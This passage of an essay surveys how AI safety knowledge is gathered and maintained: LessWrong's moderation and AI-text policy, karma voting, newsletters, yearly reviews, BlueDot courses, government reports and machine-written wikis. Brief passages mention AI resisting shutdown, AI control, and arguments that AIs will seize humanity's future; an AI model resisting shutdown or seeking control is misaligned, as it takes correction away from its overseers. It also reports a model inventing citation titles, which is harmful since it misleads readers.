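Moderators check every new user's first post or comment before it goes live. After that, the site publishes most users' work immediately, but automatically limits how often heavily downvoted users can post or comment. Authors with 50 karma can delete comments on their personal posts and ban people from replying, and those with 2,000 can do the same on front-page posts. They can also choose a moderation style, such as "Reign of Terror", which warns readers that the author will delete anything annoying.

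In 2025 the number of submissions more than tripled, largely because people were submitting text written by language models. The team redesigned its moderation screen and cut processing time by about 40%. If each submission took 40% less time, three times as many would still take about 80% more work. In *a letter to the editor*, a new member says they looked through the rejected posts to learn the site's rules and were surprised by how many moderators had rejected as known or suspected AI writing.

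LessWrong's first policy on AI-written text required authors to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, include nothing they hadn't verified, and avoid the usual style of an AI assistant. The last condition made the policy close to a ban. Moderators enforced it fairly consistently for new users but very inconsistently for established ones. LessWrong replaced the policy in 2026. Authors must now put anything a model wrote or substantially rewrote in a labelled block or a collapsible section. They can use a model for research, code or light editing without a label. Software scans each post and rejects those that look too much like unlabelled AI writing, including posts by established users.

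The team's reason is that a post should be testimony, so an author asked why they are so confident of a claim shouldn't have to reply that they didn't write the sentence and don't much believe it. One moderator worried more about the site's culture than about false statements of belief, because posting a sentence also implies that it is worth other people's attention. The moderator wanted the blocks to look like quotations so that nobody skimming a post would mistake them for the author's own text.

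The line between light and substantial editing is vague, as the team admits in a footnote: "We'll know it when we see it." Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of AI models, dictates rough drafts, has Google's Gemini turn them into prose in his style, and then edits the result. He thought the rules would force him to label several of his widely read posts. The team replied that dictation followed by light editing was fine, and that the four posts he had listed scored zero on its detector. When he suggested letting authors vouch for their text, a team member said that people, including many with high karma, are surprisingly bad at judging this.

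The EA Forum had asked authors to disclose their use of AI. Some added unnecessary disclosures, while others claimed to have heavily edited text they had barely changed. Since July 2026, the forum has been testing automatic labels based on scores from Pangram, a commercial AI detector. A detection error is more serious for the author on LessWrong, where it can block the post.

### Readers, staff and money

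The newest figures mostly come from Lightcone's appeal for donations in December 2025, which repeats some older estimates.

| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| New posts | 748 in a month | November 2025 |
| Page views | 22 million | 2025 |
| Visitors | 4.2 million | 2025 |
| Active users | 3,000 to 30,000 | Estimate from 2024 |
| Lightcone's staff | 6 | Comment on the previous year's appeal |
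| Cost of LessWrong | Over $1 million a year | Estimate from 2024 |

Inkhaven raised November's post count, which would have been about 536 without its writers. The visitor count includes some AI agents, and Habryka thinks they have roughly doubled the apparent growth in traffic. The range for active users is wide because it depends on what counts as active. Even the lower end is far above the dozen or so regular writers Arbital had, but most active users probably read much more than they write.

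The 2024 estimates also put reading time at 200,000 hours a year. At a cost of $1 million, that is about $5 per hour of reading. The EA Wiki's two grants come to about $28 per hour people spent on it in the year to October 2021. Both figures are rough, and the forum's excludes its writers' unpaid time.

Lightcone estimates that advertising would bring in only about $40,000 a year, so the site depends on donors. Lightcone's projects apart from the campus cost about $1.7 million in 2025. The commenter who counted six staff put their salaries at $1.4 million and suggested halving them. Lightcone's policy is to pay about 70% of what people could earn in industry, though it has recently paid less.

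Habryka wrote that he expected to close Lightcone Infrastructure if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026, and that he would then find somewhere for LessWrong's content to go. By June 2026, Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 raised, just above that level and well short of the $2 million goal. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists a separate $135,000 from four people who each had a budget to give away. One of them remarked that Lightcone has a harder time than most getting money from the usual funders.

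Donors fund LessWrong partly because of its influence. In 2023 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked about 350 people whose work on global risks it considered promising what had influenced them most. About 40 named LessWrong, and about 45 named Yudkowsky's writing, which the survey counted separately. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours got 125 mentions and university groups got 90. The survey went only to people who were already doing this work, so it can't show how many others the site put off.

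### What happens to old threads

The ranking formula helps new posts get quick replies by directing readers to the same few pages, but it pushes those posts down the list within days. A thread usually stops because its readers have moved on, whether or not they have settled anything, and nobody is responsible for recording where the disagreement ended. Anyone who writes a summary a month later has to add it to a post that few people will reopen, or start a new thread.

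Corrections have the same problem. On the oldest posts, comments appear in the order they were written, because the site had no threaded replies then and reordering them would scramble the conversations. In the discussion under LessWrong's *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*, one reader complained that on 17-year-old posts this buries the comments about what people have learned since. On newer posts, the highest-scoring comments come first. Early comments collect votes while the post is popular, so a better one written later stays near the bottom. Authors can add a correction to the post itself, but only if they are still around and still care.

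Newcomers repeat old arguments because they haven't seen the replies. The FAQ advises them to read for a while before posting, and says that quick downvotes probably mean they broke a norm or ignored something the site expects them to know. This prevents some repetition, but newcomers still have to find the replies they missed. Arbital's founders had complained about the same problem on the old LessWrong.

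The LessWrong team has tried to show readers more old posts. *LW Frontpage Experiments!* (2024) argued that the most important posts for a new user were very unlikely to come from the past week or two. The team began using a commercial recommendation service, and readers in the test group clicked on 20% to 30% more of what they saw, because the service picked the posts with the most provocative titles. The team then required half of the recommended posts to be more than a year old and only a fifth to be less than a month old. Clicks fell, but the team preferred the results.

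Logged-in users then saw, by default, a list drawn half from the old formula and half from the recommender. The split was a compromise, because a recommender that sends people to different posts makes it harder for a conversation to start and leaves authors unsure who will see their work. The recommender also led people to old posts without telling them what had changed since. One reader got halfway through a recommended post about OpenAI before noticing that it was two years out of date. In 2025 the team added a feed that mixes old posts and comments with new ones, though Habryka thought it showed him too many old posts and too little recent discussion.

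Tags help people find earlier threads on a subject, but a reader still has to open each one to learn which argument was a reply to which. Sequences, ordered sets of posts that any member can put together, let an author build a long argument in stages, as Ngo and the MTAIR team did, and let a newcomer follow it from the beginning. But a sequence usually gives one side's case, and the replies remain scattered under its separate posts.

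In a published dialogue, two or more people take turns writing in a shared draft. This format keeps an objection next to its answer, which an essay often doesn't, and lets the participants ask each other what they mean. But readers have to follow the whole conversation to find out what the participants agreed on. One LessWrong user asked for a feed without dialogues, preferring the "brevity and coherence" of a single author conveying one thought.

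The annual review comes closest to reassessing old posts. Users nominate posts from an earlier year, review them and vote on which have held up. According to LessWrong's *site meta*, the review of 2021's posts began in December 2022, so even the newest of them had been public for eleven months. Reviewers can say that an idea turned out to be wrong or that a later post explained it better, and their reviews appear under the original. This works well for the few dozen posts that get serious attention each year, but not for useful replies deep in minor threads.

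### Whether karma rewards insiders

One critic quoted by Lightcone thinks LessWrong's structure encourages groupthink, and wants to abolish both weighted votes and authors' power to moderate replies. Someone who writes what established users like gains karma, which gives their votes more weight in deciding what other people see. Sceptics who get downvoted gain little influence and may leave. If they do, the remaining voters agree with one another more. The critic also thinks blogs avoid this problem, and that LessWrong may be drawing writers away from them.

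The EA Forum weights votes in a similar way. In its *Vote power should scale with karma* discussion, one user whose strong votes were worth eight points thought four or five would be enough. They had seen reasonable comments in animal welfare threads sink after a couple of heavy downvotes, and linked to one that would have had a negative score without their own strong upvote.

LessWrong defends weighted voting by arguing that people who have earned the community's trust should have more say than new accounts, and the weighting does make it harder for a group of strangers to sign up and swing a vote. In the EA Forum discussion, another user argued that weighted votes help to keep moderation manageable, and said they usually agreed when a post had a negative score. But a regular who shares the community's views would probably agree with its downvotes whether or not the system was biased, so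 this is weak evidence that the system is fair. Agreement votes help somewhat by giving people another way to express disagreement, but readers can still downvote something because they disagree with it.

A single score also hides disagreement. If all votes carry equal weight, 50 votes for and 30 against give the same score as 20 for and none against, although LessWrong readers can see the number of votes by hovering over the score. *Improving on the Karma System* proposes adding a five-star rating for the quality of the writing and thought, separate from the social reward of an upvote. Raters' own views would still influence their ratings, but they would be answering a clearer question.

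None of these arguments comes with a measurement of bias, and two tests of voting provide little evidence about insiders. The recommendation experiment showed that votes are an imperfect guide to quality, since readers voted for posts with provocative titles at least as much as for others. In a more playful test, Habryka simulated a share portfolio that followed any investment advice on LessWrong whose score passed 40. It gained 80% in a year, half of that from one tip, then lost most of its value when he forgot about some options and let them expire.

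A better test could use the karma and agreement votes that the site already records. Researchers could show outside readers comments that regulars mostly agreed with and comments they mostly disagreed with, without names or scores, and ask how well each one was argued. If the readers rated both groups equally highly, but the comments that regulars disagreed with had much lower karma, the critics would have a strong case.

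## Signed essays, newsletters, courses and commissioned reports

A forum gives writers an audience and quick replies, but someone still has to turn the scattered posts into an account that a newcomer can follow. In AI safety, single authors and small teams have mostly done this in ordinary formats such as books, long posts, emails, reading lists and reports to governments.

### Books and long posts

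Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford when he published *Superintelligence*, so he had a salary and a publisher, and he didn't need anyone else to approve his wording. Readers got one set of terms and one order of argument, and for years they could assume that others in the field knew both. But only Bostrom could revise the book. Although he added an afterword to a later printing, the main argument dates from before large language models, and the shift that Adamczewski described in 2019 happened in other people's writing.

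Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* rebuilt the case for AI risk around systems trained with machine learning. Its argument has four steps: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with ours, and they will therefore gain control of humanity's future. Ngo spread the argument over six posts, so a critic who doubted the step about goals could reply under the post on goals.

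Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a list of 43 numbered points about why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. In it he complained that he had waited for somebody else to write such a list and nobody had. Paul Christiano answered with numbered lists of his own agreements and disagreements, and members of DeepMind's alignment team recorded how far each of them accepted the main claims. Arbital's team had built claim pages for much the same purpose, but here a numbered list was enough. However, the replies are separate posts, so a reader of Yudkowsky's list alone won't learn which points Christiano rejected.

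In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a short book for the general public. Each chapter directs readers to an online supplement, where linked pages answer common objections and go into more detail. This is a little like Arbital, but everyone reads the same chapters in the same order and the linked pages are optional, so nobody has to record what each reader already knows. The supplement can also change without a new edition. Its main weakness as a record of the debate is that the authors' side wrote both the objections and the answers, and a critic might have put the objections differently.

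### A weekly newsletter

Rohin Shah started the Alignment Newsletter while he was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. Someone at a seminar there suggested that everybody take turns finding new papers and sending them round. Shah was already summarising papers for his own notes, so he offered to do it every week. He tried the newsletter on his colleagues for nearly two months, then opened it to the public in April 2018. He had privately committed to at least six months, because he thought that people who had seen several newsletters fizzle out wouldn't subscribe to another.

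After a year, Shah estimated that each issue took 15 to 20 hours, including two to five from Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, who had joined as writers. Shah had spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter, about half of which he would have spent reading and summarising anyway. Roughly 450 people opened each issue, so it would save as much time as it took to produce if it saved each of them two or three minutes. It very probably did, if they would otherwise have looked for the papers themselves. But Shah couldn't tell who most of his subscribers were, and he had more of them than he thought there were researchers in the field.

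The newsletter then expanded. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), it had eight active summarisers that September, all of whom could be paid, and Georg Arndt had taken over publishing. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021) describes what happened next:

| | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
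| Share who opened an issue | Just over 50% | 39% |
| Share who clicked a link | 10–15% | 4% |

The number of people opening each issue had doubled to about 950, but the number clicking through to a paper was still around 100. Shah had gradually moved from what he called advertisements, which helped people decide whether to read a paper, to explanations, which they could read instead. He also summarised fewer papers in each issue, which may partly explain the lower click rate.

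More than half of his nine contributors had stopped writing by then, and the rest wrote only occasionally. Shah didn't consider this a failure, because the recruits had got the newsletter back to a weekly schedule, had been easier to train than he expected, and had mostly written a fair number of good summaries before leaving. He could have kept recruiting, but he now had firmer views on what mattered and chose papers partly by how well they fitted those views. He warned readers that the newsletter had become a worse overview of the field and that they shouldn't treat it as an evaluation of anybody's work.

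Shah avoided strong criticism of individual papers in the newsletter and argued about them elsewhere. The newsletter also drew little argument from readers. In the first year he got a comment on the content about once every three or four weeks, even though he also posted each issue on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. One reader explained that few people who saw a comment would care about the paper it discussed. Shah worried a little that nearly everyone in the field might adopt a belief just because they had all read it in the same email, but he doubted that one idea among so many would spread that far.

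In July 2022 Rohin Shah returned to the Alignment Newsletter after a long break and told readers he had been busy and was also a bit tired of writing it. Rob Miles's audio edition ends with issue 173, from later that month.

### Yearly reviews

A few weeks later, Larks (2022) announced in *Larks's Quick takes* that another regular summary was ending. For six years Larks, an EA Forum user with a full-time job elsewhere, had reviewed each year's AI safety research and compared the organisations doing it, to help people decide where to donate. The review took a great deal of time, and Larks now had many conflicts of interest.

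The readers' situation had also changed by 2022, when large donors such as Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund were paying for much of the field. If a small donor gave to an organisation that the large donors already supported, the money would make little difference. Giving to one they had rejected was probably a mistake. If they had never heard of an organisation because it was so small, Larks probably couldn't help the small donor assess it either. Commenters suggested hiring a research assistant, and thought the review might now do more good by changing the large donors' minds. Larks didn't take up that second idea, which would have meant writing for a different reader. FTX collapsed less than three months later, so small donors may have needed the review again sooner than expected. Larks later described the work as somewhat painful and said it had never been clear how many people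 it helped.

Gavin Leech, a forecaster who founded the research firm Arb, published *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* with a collaborator in 2023. They thought most existing maps of the field were too old to be useful, and that people no longer knew which lines of research others had dropped or just renamed. For each line of research, they listed the idea, how it was supposed to help, some of the people involved, an estimate of how many worked on it, recent results, published criticisms and funding. They expected the post to contain more than ten false claims and asked readers to point them out.

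They did this without pay and failed to get money for it afterwards. In *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, Leech asked for donations on the funding site Manifund for the next edition. A basic update would take 80 hours and cost $8,000. For $13,000, the team would check more details and write more synthesis, and for $17,000 they would also add academic work and a formal version for policymakers. By the time Open Philanthropy decided to recommend $5,000, other donors had given about $10,000, and a private donor offered the rest. The $17,000 version cost a third of what the EA Wiki had received by 2021.

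Neel Nanda funded the basic update. He expected a cheaper version to contain more errors, but thought commenters would catch most of them. The team spent about an hour on each entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* and about two hours on each in *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*. For the 2025 review, they went through every alignment paper on a large preprint server, every Alignment Forum post and a year of Twitter, starting with more than 2,000 links and keeping about 700. More than 30 people helped with comments or sources, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) paid for the work.

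Nanda's prediction was roughly right. A commenter from AE Studio reported that the three results listed in the company's entry in the 2025 review had working links but invented titles. One listed criticism didn't seem to exist, and its web address was a placeholder that a language model had apparently made up. The review's team had written the text themselves and disclosed where they used language models. Somebody from AE Studio could spot these mistakes at once, but a newcomer, for whom the review was partly intended, would probably have believed the titles. It is also hard to know how many entries were never read by someone who knew the work.

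Each edition covers a stated period and is published as a new post. A reader who opens the 2023 review in 2026 can see that it is three years old. The age of a wiki page's content is harder to tell, because the latest edit may have only corrected punctuation. The 2025 edition also has a section for research known to have stopped.

### The 2021 conversations

Summaries are less useful when people disagree about nearly everything, as Yudkowsky and several other researchers did in 2021. That autumn MIRI invited some of them to argue with him in writing on a private Discord server, and it began publishing the logs in November. Ngo discussed how hard alignment would be, and Christiano discussed how suddenly AI would improve. Shah, Ajeya Cotra and others joined further exchanges.

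Soares moderated the discussions between Ngo and Yudkowsky, and both he and Ngo wrote summaries afterwards. A moderator can ask someone to define a word or return to a question they have avoided, like the facilitators in Conklin's meetings. But the logs were long and hard to follow, and most people wouldn't have had time to read them. In 2022 Scott Alexander turned two of the main disputes into essays on his blog. These were much easier to read, but they relied on his interpretation of what each person had meant.

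The participants had very different pictures of the future but struggled to find predictions on which they differed. They eventually found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that level in July 2025. If we take 8% and 16% as the two views' predictions, the result doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view, by the formula in Arbital's guide to Bayes' rule. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now favour his by two to one. That is modest evidence from a long debate, but few disputes about AI risk have produced any evidence that both sides agreed on beforehand.

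### A course that keeps changing its reading list

The non-profit BlueDot Impact grew out of a problem that Arbital's founders would have recognised. In 2021 some people at Cambridge who wanted to work on AI safety found the important arguments scattered across the internet, so they started a reading group. Newcomers couldn't follow the discussion and left, while the regulars got tired of explaining the same basics. Dewi Erwan, one of the organisers, and Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, wrote a syllabus to prepare people for the group. Far more people were soon using the syllabus than attending the group.

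BlueDot Impact describes a course format in which people read for two or three hours a week, then discuss the material online for two hours with a facilitator and about eight others. The courses are free, and most last five weeks, or five days in an intensive version.

BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 participants for the first course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and more than 10,000 in total by 2026, including people who took courses in biosecurity. These figures are approximate. BlueDot's *Who we are*, which reviews 2023, gives over 2,000 graduates of the AI courses since 2022, but the figures for 2022 and 2023 in *About us* add up to 1,300.

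The best figures on completion come from Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*:

| Course | Attended session 8 | Submitted a project | Submitted a high-quality project |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | – | 17% | – |
| March 2024 | 71% | 36% | 15% |
| June 2024 | 67% | 50% | 28% |

Two-thirds is a high rate for a free online course that takes several hours a week for two months. Participants said the discussions made them do the reading. The increase in projects probably came from templates, weekly goals and letting people stay in the same group, but the staff made all these changes at once, so they can't tell which mattered.

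The staff revised the reading list after each round, using participants' ratings, written comments, interviews and the facilitators' opinions. In June 2024 participants gave their lowest ratings to the readings that explained what alignment was. Facilitators also thought the course didn't make its focus on catastrophic risks clear enough. Jones agreed and planned to rewrite that session. The session on the inner workings of AI models got the highest ratings but also the most complaints, because several people found it very hard. Some suggested splitting it in two.

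Splitting a session makes a course longer, and participants have limited time. The June course had one more session than the March course, and Jones thought the extra week was probably why attendance fell. Someone therefore has to decide what to leave out, a decision that wiki editors can put off indefinitely. Some of these decisions are easy. BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024) explains that staff dropped a preparatory week on machine learning because people kept confusing it with the introductory meeting.

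Other decisions about what to include are harder. The staff considered dropping AI control, which studies how to get useful work safely from an AI that may be trying to cause harm. Good readings were scarce, later sessions didn't depend on it, and people could learn it afterwards. Those were sensible reasons for a teacher, but a reading list that suits the participants can still leave out a subject the field is about to take up. The 2025 shallow review lists 22 results on control from a single year, more than for most subjects it covers.

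The discussions also leave little record. If a participant thinks of a good objection, perhaps eight people hear it, and it reaches the next group only if staff add it to the reading. One past participant wished the syllabus had included more counterarguments to the classic case, and had heard that a group at Stanford had added some. BlueDot estimated that more than 100 local groups were using its material by the end of 2023, so there may be many versions of the syllabus, with no easy way to compare them.

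The reading list is public, but BlueDot Impact (2026) rejects more than half of the applicants to its introductory strategy course and about three-quarters of those to its governance course. It tells applicants that they are applying for the community, and it wants people who already plan to act on what they learn. Selecting for such people improves the discussions and probably means that few participants are sceptics.

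When BlueDot later followed up on the 2022 course, it found that 123 graduates, or 37%, were working roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when the course began. Based on their survey answers and earlier career plans, it estimated that 20 of them, about 6% of everyone who took the course, would not have been doing so without it. This is perhaps the most convincing evidence of influence available for any of these formats, although BlueDot was judging its own work and had no comparison group.

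BlueDot is also by far the best-funded of these efforts. It has 20 staff and has raised $71 million, more than 200 times what Arbital raised from its investors in 2016, though the money also covers biosecurity and $12.6 million in grants to other people. It can also afford to advertise for participants, and in 2024 LinkedIn advertisements brought them in at about £228 each.

### Reports for governments, and a database

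After the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, with advice from a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. Panel members could comment, but Bengio and the writers had the final say. The report summarised the evidence and made no policy recommendations.

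This arrangement affected how they recorded disagreement. The first edition reports that some experts find it implausible that people might lose control of AI, others expect it, and others think it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Government officials probably need to know that the experts are divided. But unlike the published reviews of Carlsmith's report, the passage doesn't show who holds which view or where their reasoning differs.

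The first edition was out of date before it appeared. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced o3, a model that did far better than its predecessors on several difficult tests, so Bengio added a note at the front. The team later decided the field was moving too fast for one report a year. They published two shorter updates, in October and November 2025, and a second full edition in February 2026.

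The MIT AI Risk Repository is easier to keep up to date because it contains no overall argument. Its researchers collect existing lists of AI risks, copy out each risk with its source and sort it by cause and subject. They began in August 2024 with 777 risks from 43 documents and had more than 1,600 from 65 documents by April 2025. A new document adds rows to the database and seldom requires changes to old ones. A company can use the repository to check whether it has overlooked a kind of risk, but nobody can use it to judge whether that risk is real, because it records only that an author named a danger and leaves out the premises and objections.

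### Four things they had in common

Most of these efforts had a named person in charge, a deadline for the next piece, a particular reader in mind and some funding.

| Effort | In charge | Due | Intended reader | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI Ruin* | Yudkowsky | No date | People in the field | No separate budget | Finished, largely unrevised |
| Alignment Newsletter | Shah | Weekly | Safety researchers | Optional pay for helpers | Stopped in 2022 |
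| Larks's reviews | Larks | Yearly | Small donors | Spare time | Stopped in 2022 |
| Shallow reviews | Leech and colleagues | Yearly | New researchers, funders | None at first, then grants | Third edition in 2025 |
| BlueDot's courses | Staff | Start of each course | People planning careers | $71 million | Growing |
| International AI Safety Report | Bengio | International summits | Governments | Government funding | Second edition in 2026 |

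Money is the weakest explanation for the difference. Arbital had $300,000 and the EA Wiki paid Stafforini, while Larks wrote six reviews in spare time and Leech's first review was unpaid. Arbital and the EA Wiki also had people in charge for much of their existence, but no particular group of people expected something from them by a set date. By contrast, hundreds of subscribers could notice if Shah missed a week, and a course can't start without a reading list. A single essay may not need such a deadline, as *AGI Ruin* shows.

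These features help people finish things, but they don't guarantee that the work will continue. Shah's newsletter had all four and stopped anyway. It depended on his wanting to read widely, which he did when he was new to the field but less so once he had settled views. Larks lost the reader. Distill had several editors, a budget for prizes and a large audience, but its editors still burned out. BlueDot has lasted partly because the job doesn't depend on one person. Ngo helped write the first syllabus, and by 2024 Jones and others were revising it. Governments could likewise appoint another chair if Bengio left.

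The comparison is also a little unfair to wikis, because people remember the newsletters and essays that found readers. Many forgotten ones must also have had a named author and a weekly deadline.

The four features don't stop a work from going out of date either. *Superintelligence* is still in print with an argument that part of the field has moved on from, and the International AI Safety Report needed a correction within weeks. A fixed date makes this worse in one way, because the writers have to stop while news is still coming in. After the 2025 shallow review, one of its authors wrote that the team was thinking of updating it continuously. That would keep the entries more current, but the team could no longer finish, get paid and recover for a few months before starting the next one.

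## Letting language models write the pages

People tire of updating pages continuously, but a program can read new papers every night. Language models also remove Arbital's main obstacle, which was getting pages written, because they will draft any page on request, including the dull ones that volunteers avoid. They can write a version of an explanation for each of three kinds of reader, which Arbital's software needed but its writers never supplied.

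Other obstacles remain even when pages are easy to write. Readers need a reason to visit, and someone has to decide which pages should exist, notice mistakes and pay for updates. Generating drafts with a language model makes the last two harder because there is more text to maintain. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes a rule from James Shore about software written with AI. If you double your output and the upkeep of each piece stays the same, your total upkeep doubles. If each piece also needs twice as much upkeep, the total quadruples. A wiki that grows tenfold on a fixed budget therefore has to cut the upkeep of each page to a tenth. Neglect is also harder to notice in an article than in software, because neglected software tends to stop working, while an outdated article looks the same as it did when it was correct.

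### A chatbot for unusual questions

By 2023, AISafety.info's editors had covered the most common questions about AI risk, but readers also ask many unusual ones. For these, AISafety.info was building a chatbot that searched a database of alignment literature and summarised what it found, with citations. Suppose a reader asks whether an AI would still resist being switched off if its operators had told it to allow this. A system of this kind typically answers in four steps:

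1. Developers collect papers, forum posts and other texts, and cut them into passages of a few paragraphs.
2. Software turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, the same technique that Klein hoped would find duplicate posts.
3. The software does the same to the reader's question and picks out the passages whose numbers are closest to it.
4. A language model receives the question and those passages, with instructions to answer from them and cite them.

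Each step can go wrong. If nobody has collected the study in which clearer instructions ended the resistance, the chatbot can't retrieve it. Even if the study is in the database, the search may return ten restatements of the 2014 argument instead, because it selects passages by similarity of meaning, regardless of whether researchers still believe them. In the last step, the model may make something up, or cite a real paper for a claim that the paper doesn't contain. In 2023 the team reported progress in improving its database and reducing invented statements, but gave no error rate.

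Readers can use citations to check an answer, but beginners are the least likely to open a technical paper and notice that it has been misread. Reviewers had to approve the site's written answers, and the full launch had to wait for Miles. The chatbot avoids that bottleneck because its answers go to readers without review. The team wanted to make the chatbot a major part of the site and let other websites embed the search. In the appeal online in 2026, a better chatbot was still among the things the team had promised to finish.

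### Longterm Wiki

Ozzie Gooen went further and had a language model write an entire wiki, called Longterm Wiki. Gooen ran the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small non-profit that makes software for estimating uncertain quantities. He produced the wiki using scripts and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it had 676 pages by June 2026. He estimated that a basic page cost $3 to $6 and a nicer one perhaps $10 to $30.

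He planned much more than an encyclopedia. LongtermWiki, the project's planning page, describes a tool to help funders, researchers and policymakers decide where the next dollar or hour of research should go. The plan divided up the work roughly as follows:

| Part | Share of effort |
|---|---|
| Pages on risks, possible responses and models | 30% |
| A graph of cruxes | 25% |
| Showing how different assumptions lead to different priorities | 20% |
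| Turning vague disagreements into questions that evidence could settle | 15% |
| Tracking which pages have gone out of date | 10% |

So one small project was to attempt most of what Cottier and Shah, MTAIR and Arbital had tried separately. The plan also listed lessons from earlier sites, including Arbital and the EA Wiki. It recommended paying contributors, keeping a narrow focus, building on an existing platform and having a single editorial owner. Longterm Wiki had a single editorial owner, but it was a separate site with a very broad scope, and the advice about focus was easy to ignore because each extra page cost only a few dollars.

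Gooen wanted the pages to reflect roughly the median view among people in effective altruism who care most about the long-term future. He also wanted plenty of numbers, and Claude supplied many of the percentages and grades itself. Gooen warned readers that any figure without a citation might be Claude's guess. This is a bigger problem on a site about AI risk than on most others, because readers are used to seeing probabilities that somebody has thought about. Carlsmith gave reasons for each of his six probabilities, so Soares could dispute them one at a time. A guess by Claude looks much the same on the page but may have no reasoning behind it to dispute.

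A model also gave pages quality scores out of 100. The page on LessWrong got 44 and the one on the MIT AI Risk Repository got 40. Showing scores that low is candid, but readers can't tell from them which sentences to distrust.

### What the automatic checks found

The project also used software to compare its data with outside sources. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* shows the results from May 2026:

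| Result | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 7,562 | 74% |
| Some problem | 1,363 | 13% |
| Could not be checked, including 265 dead links | 1,314 | 13% |

The same page advertises an accuracy rate of 98%. The site calculated this by dividing the number of confirmed records by the total of confirmed, contradicted (141) and outdated (28) records. This leaves out nearly 1,200 records with other problems, as well as everything the software couldn't check. If every record with a problem counts as a failure, the rate falls to 85%. Some of the other problems may be trivial, but a reader who sees "98%" will probably assume that only one statement in fifty needs rechecking.

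The checks still seem worth having. If a person needed five minutes for each record, reviewing all 10,239 would take about 850 hours, while reviewing only the 2,677 that the software didn't confirm would take about 220. This saving depends on the confirmations being right, and a program can misread a source when checking as well as when writing.

Many of the records are also simple facts, such as an organisation's revenue, which are much easier to check than whether a page describes somebody's argument fairly. But a correct number can still mislead without its context. A reader asked about a figure of 36% on the wiki's page about the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away at least half their wealth. Gooen traced it to a report on the pledge, which found that eight of the 22 deceased American signatories had kept the promise. Some of the estates were still unsettled, so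 the figure might change. Gooen reminded the reader that he wasn't writing the wiki directly, and recommended being "a bit paranoid" about specifics.

### Cheap drafts and expensive upkeep

At $3 to $6 a page, first drafts of all 676 pages would have cost about $2,000 to $4,000. AISafety.info had spent roughly $360 on fellowships for each live answer, and the EA Wiki's two grants came to $51,200. But these draft costs exclude Gooen's time and any human checking. The 2025 shallow review took about two hours per entry. At that rate, and at the $14 an hour that AISafety.info's fellows earned, checking 676 pages would cost about $19,000, or five to nine times as much as drafting them. Someone who knew the subject well enough to catch subtle mistakes would probably charge more.

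If refreshing a page costs as much as drafting one, refreshing the whole site monthly would cost between $24,000 and $49,000 a year. Refreshing each page once a year, or only when something relevant happens, would be far cheaper, but the second option requires a person or program to recognise what is relevant.

According to its own notice, nobody has actively maintained Longterm Wiki since May 2026. The most likely reason is that Gooen was leaving. In June, Gooen (2026) announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that he would start working on AI safety at Google DeepMind the following week, which left QURI with no full-time employees. He had felt constrained by the cost of computing and had become more worried that very powerful AI might arrive soon. In the comments, he added that raising money had been difficult because most funders in effective altruism were focusing on other areas.

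The announcement lists the projects QURI would keep running and those it would close, but Longterm Wiki is on neither list, so the connection is an inference. The dates fit, though, and nobody has offered another explanation. QURI had enough money to keep its main software going for at least four years, so hosting costs probably weren't the reason. The wiki had lost its single editorial owner, much as the EA Wiki did when Stafforini moved on, and it still needed one even though a model could write a page for $3.

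### Grokipedia stops updating

Longterm Wiki was one man's experiment and might have lasted longer with a large company behind it. Grokipedia, a machine-written rival to Wikipedia, did have that backing. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and it had more than six million by the following August. Readers can't edit the articles but can suggest changes, which xAI's model Grok is supposed to accept or reject.

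DiResta and Robertson (2026) investigated those suggestions in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, after noticing that some had been waiting for more than six weeks. To find out whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, they suggested adding an easily confirmed fact, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June, but nothing happened. They then looked at 34,519 pages with at least one suggestion and found no decisions from the previous three months. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found that the main text hadn't changed on any of them. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. DiResta and Robertson couldn't tell whether xAI had abandoned the site or was preparing a major revision.

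The researchers studied how Grokipedia's articles were maintained and didn't measure their accuracy, though they thought many were thorough and well structured. Before the freeze, Grokipedia's software had approved or made about three-quarters of the factual corrections it received. But xAI's own automated systems had submitted about 58% of all suggestions, so the software was often reviewing xAI's own proposals. The approval rate is therefore weak evidence that the corrections were right.

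Before the freeze, the typical suggestion got a decision in about three minutes, and some people responded with a great deal of unpaid work. Thirteen of them made nearly 40,000 suggestions, about 43% of all human suggestions, and one made more than 8,000. Yuan had liked Math.StackExchange partly because he got responses so quickly, and a model can respond quickly even on a site with no other editors. After the decisions stopped, contributors still sent about 216 suggestions a week, fewer than before.

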